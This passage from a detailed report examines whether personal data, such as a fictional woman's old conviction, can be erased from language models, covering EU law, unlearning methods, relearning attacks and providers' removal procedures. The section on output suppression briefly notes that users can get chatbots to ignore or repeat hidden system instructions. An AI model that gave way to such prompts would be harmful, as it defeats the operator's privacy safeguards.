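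Erasure is even harder to apply to derived models. Companies and hobbyists train published models further, combine them and publish the results, which other people adapt again. Grasshoff and colleagues call these descendants "models in the dark", after a Persian expression for unseen contributors, because participants usually know only those directly before and after them in the chain. If the original model contained Marta K.'s conviction, a descendant may contain it too, and the descendant's developer may never have heard of her or had a copy of the reports.

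A request to the original developer doesn't change the model's descendants, which other developers have made by training it further. A small company that runs one descendant can change only that model, and it probably has neither the training data nor the money to retrain it. Even a corrected version of the original that reaches every developer may not solve the problem, because they can't replace a descendant's weights with the corrected ones without losing the later training.

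Marta K. could go to a search engine instead of to each of the forty websites that carried the agency story. The large platforms that host some published models for download are similar central points. A platform could attach a notice to a model and to any models it knows were built from it, or withdraw old versions. That would make new copies harder to get, but it wouldn't affect copies on people's own computers.

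### What authorities and courts have done

European authorities have issued far more guidance on these questions than decisions. In 2025 the EDPB's annual coordinated enforcement action, in which national authorities examine the same issue in parallel, covered the right to erasure. CNIL's *Failure to respect the rights of individuals* (2026) describes a €300,000 fine that the French authority imposed after an investigation connected with that action. The fine was against EXTIA, which recruits consultants for IT and engineering projects. Former employees and applicants had complained of trouble getting their data erased. If companies still mishandle requests to erase ordinary personnel records, they are unlikely to handle requests about model weights any better.

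Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead regulator for many of the largest technology companies and now has Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, covers its supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies take part voluntarily, usually before they launch a product, and the Commission keeps this work separate from its formal inquiries. The report's observations on AI include chapters on legal basis and the right to object but none on erasure. Early advice may persuade a developer to filter its corpus, which would help people like Marta K. more than any later remedy, but it doesn't settle what happens to people whose data are already in a model.

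Italy took the strongest action against a chatbot developer. In April 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training. OpenAI also had to let them correct false statements about themselves or, if correction was technically impossible, have them erased. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, partly because it found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis. A court in Rome annulled that decision in March 2026, so it is no longer a safe precedent for arguing that training was unlawful.

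In Germany, a consumer organisation tried to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused an injunction in May 2025, after a summary examination. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, and took into account that users could object or make their posts private. Some posts contain sensitive information about people other than the author. The court relied on *GC and Others*, more than a year before the EDPB's draft, and held that the prohibition on processing such information takes effect once the person concerned asks for removal.

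The ruling is less favourable to developers of news-trained models than it may seem. Facebook users could find out about Meta's plan and change a setting, which Marta K. cannot do for a newspaper's account of her trial. If the prohibition takes effect on request, someone who makes a request is in a stronger position than the millions who don't. Neither the Italian nor the German proceedings required a developer to remove a named person's old conviction from a model's weights.

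### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, in November 2025. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the part amending the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, has been in force since July 2026 and postpones several deadlines. That part doesn't change Article 17 of the GDPR. The part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation.

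The Commission wanted a new Article 88c to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* also describes a new exception in Article 9 for unwanted sensitive data that end up in training sets. It distinguishes this exception from an AI Act provision on deliberately using sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

In April 2026, member states' compromise text explicitly rejected the AI training clause, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the governments agreed a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that includes the clause as Article 88bis. They did reject the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, so their text would not take models outside the GDPR by narrowing that definition.

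Supporters argue that the package will make the rules simpler and cheaper to follow. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council presidency, said it would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness. Another argument is that the package would increase legal certainty. Cornelißen notes that developers often rely on legitimate interest already, although its use for training has been legally disputed, and the new article would write it into the law.

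Critics see the clause as a blanket permission, and noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb argues that the law would automatically assume that a company's interest prevails whenever it uses data in the context of AI, even data about people who have never been its customers. The Council's text refers to the right to object, but noyb replies that this right would apply anyway, so the reference adds no protection. In November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league (LDH) appealed to EU legislators not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

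noyb also says that Germany supported the clause. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany voted against the Council's position, together with Austria and Estonia. The two accounts are compatible if Germany liked the AI clause and disliked the rest, and the objections that Rudl describes do concern the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

The clause would matter less for Marta K. than either side suggests. It would make it harder to argue that a developer had no legal basis for scraping the news, but she would keep her right to object, which is her best ground for erasure. The clause also concerns the general legal basis in Article 6, and the separate exception for unwanted data concerns Article 9, while her conviction comes under Article 10. noyb's criticism is stronger for people who don't know that a model contains anything about them,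 since they will never object.

The European Parliament still has to adopt a position before negotiations with the Council can begin. Rudl reported that this should happen in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, because Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, says in *Digital Omnibus* (7 December 2026) that talks in the Parliament have paused over a split within the EPP, the Parliament's largest group. Members also have many proposed amendments left to settle, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) covers more than 1,000 to the privacy rules alone.

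### California's different answer

Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has stated that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. A developer in California therefore can't argue, as the Hamburg authority does, that a model by its nature can't contain personal information. Europe leaves this question to opinions and draft guidelines.

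But the same law excludes much of what newspapers print. Its definition of personal information leaves out publicly available information, which includes lawfully released government records and information that a business reasonably believes is lawfully available to the public from widely distributed media. It also leaves out truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public concern. The right to deletion is even narrower and covers only what a business collected from the person making the request.

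A Californian in Marta K.'s position would therefore probably lose before the cost of retraining became an issue. Her conviction would be in public court records and the press, and the developer would have got it from a web crawl, not from her. The GDPR has no such exclusion. Californian law would help her more with private details that she had typed into a chatbot herself.

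## Removing a person by retraining or unlearning

If a developer agrees to erase Marta K.'s conviction from its model, it must first decide what counts as success. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gave a definition that later researchers have largely kept. A procedure unlearns a text exactly if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained without that text. The starting weights and the order of the texts are random, so the same data can produce many different models, and the new model needn't match any particular one of them.

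Approximate unlearning relaxes this condition. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 earlier works, write the relaxed version as

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + ζ,

where U is the unlearned model, R is a model retrained without the data, and S is any set of possible models. The same must hold with U and R swapped. If ε and ζ are both zero, the unlearning is exact. The formula looks like the one for differential privacy, but that method only limits what a text contributes to a model, and Bourtoule and colleagues point out that forgetting requires the contribution to be zero.

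Most unlearning methods for language models have no proven value of ε. Researchers instead ask the unlearned model a set of questions and compare its answers with those of a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) stresses that matching answers to a limited set of questions don't prove exact unlearning.

The definition also concerns texts, not people. If the developer retrains without the three local reports but keeps the forty agency copies, this counts as exact unlearning of the three reports, but the new model can still connect Marta K. with the theft. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient list of texts to forget can omit some that contributed to what the model learned.

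### What full retraining costs

Few developers publish the cost of a training run, but *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports the computing time for a small one. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens took 512 Nvidia H100 chips three days, or 36,864 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $92,000.

The cost of retraining rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, about the scale of Meta's larger Llama 3 model, would need about 150 times as much computing, which would cost about $14 million. The developer would also have to repeat the later training that turns the model into a chatbot, and no company would do all this for each request.

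### Retraining only a part

Bourtoule and colleagues tried to make exact unlearning take less computation with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The developer divides the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. To remove a text, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each shard is also split into slices, which the developer adds to the training one at a time, saving the weights before each addition. Retraining can then start from the weights saved just before the slice containing the text was added.

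With 20 shards, removing one text means retraining 5% of the system. If n texts are scattered at random, the share of the system they affect is on average

1 − 0.95^n.

Removing 60 texts together would affect about 95% of the shards on average, so the developer would avoid almost no retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. Removing Marta K.'s 43 reports alone could eliminate most of the benefit, since they would affect about 18 of the 20 shards (89%) on average.

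The developer could put all the reports about her in one shard, if its software recognised before training that they belonged together. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest something similar for companies that can predict which data people will ask to remove.

SISA was tested on classifiers, which sort items into categories, using 20 shards of 50 slices each. Unlearning was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on shopping records, and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on photographs of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, unlearning was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, although starting from an already trained model avoided most of that loss.

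Language modelling is closer to the harder case. A chatbot built this way would need 20 language models, each trained on a twentieth of the text, and the developer would have to run all of them and combine their outputs for every answer.

SISA's guarantee also requires that erasure requests not depend on what the trained models do, according to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). People in the news are likely to break this condition. Marta K. would probably ask for erasure because a chatbot had mentioned her theft. Her request would then depend partly on the random choices made in training, so the models left after her removal would no longer be a fair sample of those trained without her. The paper shows that a modified version of SISA, which selects each shard independently, can also cover such requests.

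### A model with a removable news part

Shi and colleagues trained their small model for FlexOlmo, a system that keeps the influence of whole datasets separate within a single model. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each token to a few of several sub-networks, called experts. Developers normally train the experts together, but Shi and colleagues first trained a public model, froze its weights, and then trained seven more experts separately, each on its own dataset alongside the frozen model. Each expert has its own entry in the router. Deleting an expert and its entry removes all the weights that its dataset influenced.

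One of the seven experts was trained on news articles, which the researchers picked out of a web corpus with a classifier and kept out of the public data. On a news-writing test, the public model scored 76.0 and the complete model 80.7. Removing the news expert from the complete model lowered its score on this test but left its scores on most others about the same.

Deleting the news expert would remove Marta K.'s theft from the model, along with everything else learned from that dataset, including elections and wars. But each expert was trained on only 50 billion tokens, a twentieth as many as the public model. A developer could therefore switch off the news expert as soon as a removal request arrived and train a replacement without the reports about her.

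That would take much less computation than full retraining, but it would cover only pages the classifier had labelled as news. If a blog had copied the agency story and the classifier had labelled the copy as something else, the copy would be in the public data, which every version of the model keeps.

Developers can't make existing mixture-of-experts models forget data simply by deleting one expert. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Qwen models of this kind spread the data to be forgotten over several experts. Even a design with removable experts may keep information from a deleted expert in the weights that the experts share. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which the developer averages those weights over all the experts. It recommends leaving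 the average unchanged after removing an expert only if perfect unlearning isn't needed.

### How approximate unlearning works

Approximate unlearning trains the finished model a little further to undo part of what it learned, which takes far less computing than retraining. *SHRED* (2026), for instance, reports that each unlearning run on models with 8 billion weights needed a single chip.

The developer collects a forget set F, such as the reports about Marta K., and usually a retain set R of texts whose content the model should keep. It then adjusts the weights to minimise

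L = L_forget + λ × L_retain,

where λ determines how much weight the second goal receives.

The simplest choice for the first term is gradient ascent:

L_forget = average over F of log p(text).

Ordinary training makes each text more probable, while gradient ascent makes a chosen text less probable. At every step, the developer calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the probability of the court report, then changes all the weights in the direction that lowers it. The procedure has no natural end, because the logarithm of the probability can keep falling without limit. The same weights also help the model write other sentences, so a long run can ruin the model.

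The retention term is meant to prevent this. It can be the ordinary training loss on the retain set,

L_retain = −average over R of log p(text),

or a penalty for departing from the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position in a retained text, the developer adds up

p_old(token) × log(p_old(token) / p_new(token))

over all the possible next tokens. The sum is zero if the two models make the same prediction and grows as they diverge.

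Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the first term so that the push weakens as the text becomes less probable:

L_forget = −(2/β) × average over F of log σ(−β × log(p_new(text) / p_old(text))),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). The effect is easiest to see in the size of each step. If r = p_new(text) / p_old(text), NPO multiplies the step that gradient ascent would take by

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

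At first r is 1, so the factor is also 1 and the two methods do the same thing. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a passage then becomes 2.7 times less probable. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor falls to about 0.014, and NPO almost stops.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, use an explicit stopping rule. Their method compares each token of the text to be forgotten with the model's most probable alternatives and stops once enough of the original tokens no longer dominate. They also prove an upper limit on the probability that the model reproduces a passage. For example, if the original token has a probability of at most 50% at 45 of a passage's 50 positions, the chance that the model writes the whole passage is at most about 3 in 100 trillion.

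The limit applies only to that exact wording, so a model could satisfy it and still reveal her offence by completing "Marta K. admitted the" with "theft" half the time.

Another group of methods edits hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token on the way to an answer. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, run many questions about one person through a model, along with questions about other people. The difference between the average states for the two groups gives a direction associated with that person. They split each state h into a part along this direction and the rest, and reduce only the first:

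h_new = h_rest + s × h_person,

where s is below 1 if the state points strongly in the person's direction. They then train a small set of added weights to reproduce the effect.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, instead move the model's internal states after a person's name towards those it has when it says it isn't sure. Their method needs the name and 20 to 30 invented prompts but none of the original texts, so it would suit a company that no longer has its training data. The whole procedure took about 46 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model on a standard test.

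### Eight methods on BBC news

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning on real news in *MUSE*. They trained the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 on BBC articles published after the model's release. They divided the articles into a set to be forgotten (0.8 million tokens) and a set to be kept (1.6 million tokens). A second copy, trained only on the kept articles, showed how a perfectly unlearned model would behave.

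The researchers used six criteria. The model should no longer copy the forgotten articles, answer questions about them, or reveal that they were in its training data. To meet the company's needs, the model should also keep its other knowledge, and the method should handle large removal requests and several in a row.

The first, second and fourth columns below show how much the wording of the model's answers overlaps with the correct text, from 0 to 100. Leakage, measured by membership inference, should be close to zero. A large negative value means the articles are still recognisable as training data, while a large positive value means the model assigns them an abnormally low probability.

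| Model | Copying | Questions on forgotten articles | Leakage | Questions on kept articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + training on kept articles | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | −96.1 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
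| NPO + training on kept articles | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 | 40.5 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | −99.8 | 55.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

In the task vector method, the developer trains a copy of the model further on the articles to be forgotten, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter uses a similar copy to correct the token probabilities while the model is answering.

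Without a retention term, gradient ascent and NPO left a model that couldn't answer questions about either the forgotten articles or the kept ones, even though their scores in the first two columns look perfect. Even the retrained model scored 33.1 on the forgotten articles, presumably because some answers are easy to guess or share common words, so a score of zero is a sign of damage. Task vectors did no damage because they removed almost nothing.

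The most instructive result for a person in the news is for NPO with training on the kept articles, which cut copying from 58.4 to 1.2 but lowered the score for questions about the forgotten articles only from 63.9 to 54.6. A regulator who fed this model the opening of an article would think the text was gone, even though the model would often still answer a user's ordinary questions about it.

To imitate successive requests, Lee and colleagues divided a larger forget set of 3.3 million tokens into four equal parts and removed them one after another. The models' answers about the kept articles tended to get markedly worse with each request, and they also got worse when a single request covered more text. The researchers concluded that the methods weren't ready for sequential requests. A company that handled requests every month would reach its fourth three months after the first.

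MUSE leaves two matters open. Its models learned the articles in a short round of extra training just before the unlearning, whereas a chatbot would have learned about Marta K. during pre-training, perhaps from dozens of pages. Lee and colleagues also chose the articles to remove at random, so the same person could appear in both the removed and the retained articles.

Newer methods do better, though less so on news than on simpler tests. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) scored eleven of them on how well a model forgets names and other specific details and how well it retains them elsewhere, with 1 the best score. On TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors, a variant of gradient ascent called WGA scored 0.978 for forgetting and 0.984 for retention. On the BBC articles, WGA scored 0.570 and 0.706. NPO had the highest forgetting score on the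 articles, 0.908, but its retention score was 0.604.

### Tests on real people

*RWKU* (2024) tests unlearning on 200 famous people, with 13,131 questions about what a model should forget. The model already learned about these people in pre-training, so researchers don't have to teach it the facts first. According to *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which uses RWKU, the test also measures what the model still knows about related people and how well it does on general exams.

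Mahmood and colleagues wrote their own set of questions about real people and tried to recover the forgotten information indirectly. They used aliases, descriptions and other languages, masked the name, or spread a question over several turns. The original Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights revealed information about the person in 63.89% of these attempts, compared with 20.15% after they applied their own unlearning method.

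With four rival methods, between 54.41% and 74.63% of attempts succeeded, and three of the methods did worse than the untouched model. The researchers acknowledge that the rivals weren't specially adapted to resist such questions. Even so, a reduction of about two thirds is among the best results of 2026 on real people, although one attempt in five still succeeds.

How often a model names a person is a poor measure of what it retains about them. A model treated with ReGLU, a rival method, named the forgotten person in only 1.52% of its answers to the ordinary test questions, yet indirect questions succeeded 72% of the time. Mahmood and colleagues therefore also measured the probability of words associated with the person during the first ten tokens of an answer. After they applied their own method to a Llama model with 3 billion weights, it never gave the name, but these words became three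 times as probable as before. They describe their results as evidence of a weaker association, not as a guarantee of deletion.

Famous people are an odd choice for studying the right to be forgotten, since many of them would have no claim to it. They also make some methods easier to apply. Questions about a film star whom the model has learned well produce a distinctive direction in its hidden states. If the model has barely learned who Marta K. is, the direction for her may mostly reflect the spelling of her name and the country it suggests, and weakening it could affect other women more than her. Researchers could test this with invented people who are rarely mentioned in the training data. *SHRED* has already used the Hubble models, whose developers know how often each biography appeared in that data.

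### How unlearned facts return

Further training can make an answer improbable without removing what produced it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues call this shallow unlearning. In an experiment on images, they removed one category from several models and then tried to recover it by making limited changes to the weights. Of the three approximate methods they compared, which included gradient ascent, only fine-tuning produced a model that behaved much like the retrained model under this attack.

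*RepSelect* (2026) describes a comparable test for language models. The researchers make a model forget ten famous people, using 801 passages about them. An attacker then trains the model on 400 of the passages and asks about the people again. A model that had never known them could learn only what those 400 passages contain, so anything else the attacked model recalls about them must have survived the unlearning.

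Personal details that a model has stopped producing can return without an attacker. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted real email addresses into training text, each only once, and checked the model at regular intervals. The model stopped producing some addresses, then produced them again after training on later text that contained parts of them, such as a first name.

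The model produced other addresses for the first time long after it had seen them. The researchers repeated the training without the later text that overlapped with the names in 177 such addresses, and the model then produced only 10 of them. The study shows that an ordinary update can bring back details that seemed to be gone, but it doesn't measure how durable unlearning is, because nobody had tried to unlearn these addresses.

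Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Companies round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.412 to 0.409 and compression rounds both values to 0.4, the change is lost. Methods with a retention term are probably more vulnerable, since they are designed to keep the new weights close to the old ones.

Rewording a question can be enough to recover removed information, as it was when Nolte and colleagues edited the name of the American president. Methods that act on hidden states partly address this, and Mahmood and colleagues' lower recovery rate suggests that they help. Zhang, Xia and colleagues offer a mathematical bound on how much of the forgotten material a limited change to the weights can recover. The bound applies to certified unlearning, in which the developer trains the model further on the retained data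 while adding random noise. Even with such a bound, the model can relearn the story in a later training run from a page that is still online.

### Effects on other people

A model has no separate set of weights for each person, so removing one person's details can damage what it retains about others. In the BBC test, the methods that removed a substantial part of the articles to be forgotten also scored 17% to 100% lower than the retrained model on the articles to be kept. For a person in the news, the facts most at risk are probably those about people with similar names, other defendants at the same court, and other people in the story. If a model stops connecting Marta K. with theft but starts connecting the shop's owner with it, the removal has helped her but harmed the owner.

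Unlearning can also reveal that someone asked for a text to be removed. A model that was not trained on a court report assigns it about the same probability as other court reports. After too much gradient ascent, the model assigns the removed report a far lower probability, and someone who has the article can notice the difference. Tiwary and colleagues point out that this shows both that the text was in the training data and that someone wanted it removed. The same weakness let Xue, Magno and colleagues identify people from Google's delisted pages. The KL penalty kept the BBC articles from becoming abnormally improbable, but they remained almost as easy to recognise as training data.

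Even exact retraining can harm people who never asked to be removed. Borkar and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, on Wikipedia text containing email addresses and gave it 25,000 prompts. They removed every address it output, trained the original model again on the remaining text, and repeated the same prompts. The new model output addresses that the first had not. They had to remove addresses and retrain four times before the prompts produced no more addresses.

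Chance differences between training runs don't explain this, because the retrained models revealed more distinct addresses than fresh copies of the first model did. Removing a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. The newly exposed addresses had already been unusually probable under the first model, so apparently they had been close to appearing, and removing the others was enough to make them appear.

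Adding data can do more harm than removing it. When the researchers doubled the number of addresses in the training text, the number they could extract rose from 57 to 283, and some of the newly extractable addresses had been in the text from the start. These findings all concern email addresses in a small model that had just trained on them, and nobody has shown the same for convictions in a large chatbot. Still, a company that removes Marta K. should also check whether its new model reveals more about other people than the old one.

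### Proof of removal

Bourtoule and colleagues' definition requires the company to convince the person that it has removed the data. They regard retraining from scratch as proof in itself, but Marta K. can't watch a company train a model. Inspecting the weights wouldn't help her either, because two training runs on the same data give different weights, and runs on different data could in principle give the same ones.

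Tiwary and colleagues propose that companies provide a measurement. For each text, the company compares the model before and after unlearning:

G = average over the tokens of [log p_before(token) − log p_after(token)].

If the probability of "theft" in the report falls from 10% to 0.1%, that token contributes 4.6. G should be near zero for texts the company meant to keep. The researchers call a method auditable if G clearly separates the forgotten texts from the kept ones, and they measure the separation with a detection score like those used for membership inference. The eleven methods had an average score of 0.85 on the BBC articles.

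To raise the score, they train the unlearned model further until the forgotten tokens are, on average, about 400 times less probable than before. This makes the removal easy to demonstrate but also easier for outsiders to detect. To counter this, when the chatbot answers, the original model drafts a reply and the system calculates G for the draft. If G is too high, the system rejects the draft and has the original model write another without the words that raised G.

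The average detection score on the BBC articles rose to 0.99, but the retention score fell from 0.569 to 0.380. The researchers attribute this drop to names and phrases shared by the forgotten and kept articles, which cause the system to reject correct answers.

A more basic drawback for someone who wants erasure is that the weights containing the conviction stay in use. The original model generates every answer and the unlearned one only checks it, so the method is much closer to an output filter than to removal. It is also unsafe for published models, because anyone with both sets of weights could compare them and find out exactly what the company had been asked to delete.

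The score is still useful, although the company calculates it and the person has to trust the result. It shows that a known text has become less probable, but it can't rule out that a differently worded question would make the model reveal the fact. A regulator with access to both models could calculate G independently, then ask indirect questions and run a relearning test.

### Removing Marta K. but not her namesakes

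The developer would start by searching its training data for Marta K.'s full name and her town. This should find the three local reports and most of the agency copies, and near-duplicate detection software could find copies that other sites had shortened or misspelled. The software would probably miss a forum comment or a later article that mentions the case in half a sentence. Missing one such comment would matter far less than missing forty copies, but a developer that plans to retrain should still keep looking for these mentions.

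The 43 reports would make a poor forget set for approximate unlearning. Most of them have the same wording, so the model might only stop producing that wording, as happened when NPO was applied to the BBC articles. They also contain information that nobody asked to remove, such as how the court works. The developer would probably do better with a few dozen statements and questions that link her to the theft in different words and languages, including some that describe her without naming her. It could then lower the probability of only the words that state the offence.

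The retain set should contain what the procedure is most likely to damage, including other thefts tried at the same court and facts about the town. Tan and colleagues also add invented prompts about people whose names resemble the target's. These prompts protect a woman with a surname similar to Marta K.'s but not one with exactly the same name, because the method responds to the name itself and would make the model unsure about both women. The model can learn to tell them apart only if the forget set mentions Marta K.'s town or the year of her trial and the retain set mentions the other woman's town or profession. The developer would then be processing data about someone who never contacted it, so it should use no more of that data than it needs.

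Many users will type only the name. The model should then mention theft no more often than it does for an invented name, and it should answer in the same way. If it declined to discuss Marta K. but answered questions about invented women, an employer might well guess that she had something to hide.

The usual relearning test wouldn't work for Marta K., because nearly every report about her states the same offence. Passages about a famous person contain many different facts, so a tester can train the model on half of them and ask about the rest. For Marta K., the tester could instead delete the offence from the reports, briefly train a copy of the model on them, and check whether it produces "theft" again. Repeating this with an invented name in place of hers would show how much of the result was guesswork.

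The developer would need to repeat these tests after every update. A new crawl may collect the agency story again, and training on new articles about another Marta may restore what the model had learned about this one.

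## Blocking answers about a person instead of changing the model

A developer that can't afford to retrain its model, and doubts that unlearning will last, can leave Marta K.'s conviction in the weights and stop the chatbot from mentioning it, which is called output suppression. It costs little, takes effect quickly and is roughly what chatbot providers offer people who complain. Whether she should have to accept it instead of erasure depends partly on how the block works.

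### Ways to withhold an answer

The crudest method is a name filter, a separate program that stops a conversation when a name on its list appears. It doesn't change the model's weights, so they still contain whatever the model learned about Marta K. Exact matching also misses many references to her. In Polish, for example, "Marta" becomes "Marty" or "Martę" depending on the grammar, and an answer can call her "the defendant" throughout. The filter also stops conversations about any other woman with the same name. A narrower version could act only when her name appears with a word such as "theft" or "stole", so that the chatbot could still help her namesake write a job application.

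A classifier is a second model that reads each draft answer and estimates whether it reveals, for example, a private person's old conviction. It can recognise a paraphrase, but it makes mistakes, and these add up when many people use the chatbot. Suppose the model mentions the theft in 60% of its answers about Marta K. and the classifier catches 99% of those. An employer who asks once has a 0.6% chance of seeing the theft, but if a hundred employers each ask once, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them sees it. A stricter classifier would let fewer of these answers through, but it would also block more answers about ministers convicted of fraud. This method, too, leaves the model's weights unchanged.

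The provider can also put a hidden instruction at the start of every conversation, telling the model not to discuss the criminal records of private people. Models usually follow such instructions, but users can sometimes write prompts that get a model to ignore them. Naming Marta K. in the instruction would be reckless, because users sometimes get a chatbot to repeat its hidden instructions.

Training a model to decline questions about private people changes its weights, so it isn't strictly output suppression. But it mainly changes how readily the model answers, and the link between her name and the theft can survive. ChatGPT, for instance, rarely completed the memorised passages that Nasr and colleagues tested. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) described training of this kind for Claude, meant to keep it from repeating personal data picked up in training "even if prompted".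 The company's current notice makes a weaker claim, listing privacy among the values that Claude may need to weigh. An advantage of this method is that it covers people who never complain, but the model has to judge who is a private person, often from very little information.

When a chatbot searches the web, the provider can remove specific pages from the results before the model reads them. This doesn't change the weights, so the model may still mention the theft if it learned about it in training. If it didn't, removing the pages may be all that Marta K. needs.

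### OpenAI's removal procedure

In *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, OpenAI invites requests from anyone, with or without an account, who believes that ChatGPT's answers contain information about them that is "inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant, or no longer appropriate". The wording closely follows the CJEU's in *Costeja*. A legally authorised representative can apply for someone else, and OpenAI may ask for documents to confirm the authorisation.

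Applicants go to OpenAI's Privacy Portal and choose "Remove personal data from ChatGPT responses". They must give a contact email, list the details that appear in the answers, and prove their identity, for example with a government-issued document. They must also link to the chats and explain precisely why the information should be removed. OpenAI advises them to add the addresses of any web pages the chats cite.

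The links could be an obstacle because, if the theft appears only rarely in the chatbot's answers, Marta K. would have to type in her name repeatedly, perhaps with questions about a conviction. ChatGPT uses users' data for training by default, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), so she should turn that setting off first.

OpenAI then weighs her privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers:

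- whether she has a public or professional role, and whether the information relates to it
- how old the information is and whether it still describes her situation
- how sensitive it is, and how it affects her private life, safety or opportunities
- whether it helps people understand public matters or judge someone's professional services
- whether she was a child at the time
- for a conviction, how much time has passed and whether the information reflects the outcome of the case.

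Information from a court or an official register may be of public interest, but OpenAI accepts that this doesn't justify keeping it available indefinitely. No single factor is decisive, although one heavily weighted factor can outweigh several others. Nearly all the factors would favour Marta K. BH, whose case ended without a trial, would have to send the document proving this, because OpenAI judges accuracy on the evidence supplied and can't investigate disputed facts. Microsoft gives itself more freedom, warning on Bing's delisting form that it may consult other sources.

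If OpenAI approves a request, it promises to prevent the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers. It doesn't promise to delete anything from the weights, explain how it will block the information, or give a deadline. It also doesn't extend the promise to products that other companies build on its models. The procedure doesn't cover web pages or search engines, so applicants have to contact the companies that run them separately. OpenAI notes that people may call this an "erasure" request, but it offers something closer to delisting. Anyone it refuses can complain to a data protection authority.

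A complaint that reached Ireland from the Netherlands shows how OpenAI handles personal data in its training data. In June 2023, the complainant asked the company for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train its models. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) summarises OpenAI's reply from autumn 2024. OpenAI said it had no index of people but could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, and had not found this person's. It committed to filtering their verified personal data out of future training runs.

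A court report from 2011 is unlikely to contain Marta K.'s email address, so that search would find nothing about her, and a filter based on her email address would let all 43 reports into the next model's training data. She would need OpenAI to filter by the reports' web addresses, or by her name and town together. The Irish regulator closed the case after the complainant stopped replying, so it never ruled on whether OpenAI had done enough.

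### Other providers

Anthropic, which makes Claude, asks for the person's name and email address, the prompt, a screenshot or description of the answer, and any web addresses involved. A screenshot is easier to provide than a link to the chat, especially if someone else got the answer. The company may refuse if the public interest favours keeping the information available. It promises to reply within the GDPR's time limits where that law applies. It also says it will make a "reasonable effort" to correct false statements, but warns that it may not always be able to.

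People can complain to Google through the "Report legal issue" option in the menu below an answer. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists a right to object and a right to have inaccurate data in answers corrected. Marta K. would have to object, since the report of her theft is accurate. Neither Google nor Anthropic explains its criteria there in nearly as much detail as OpenAI does, so she would have to guess which facts to send.

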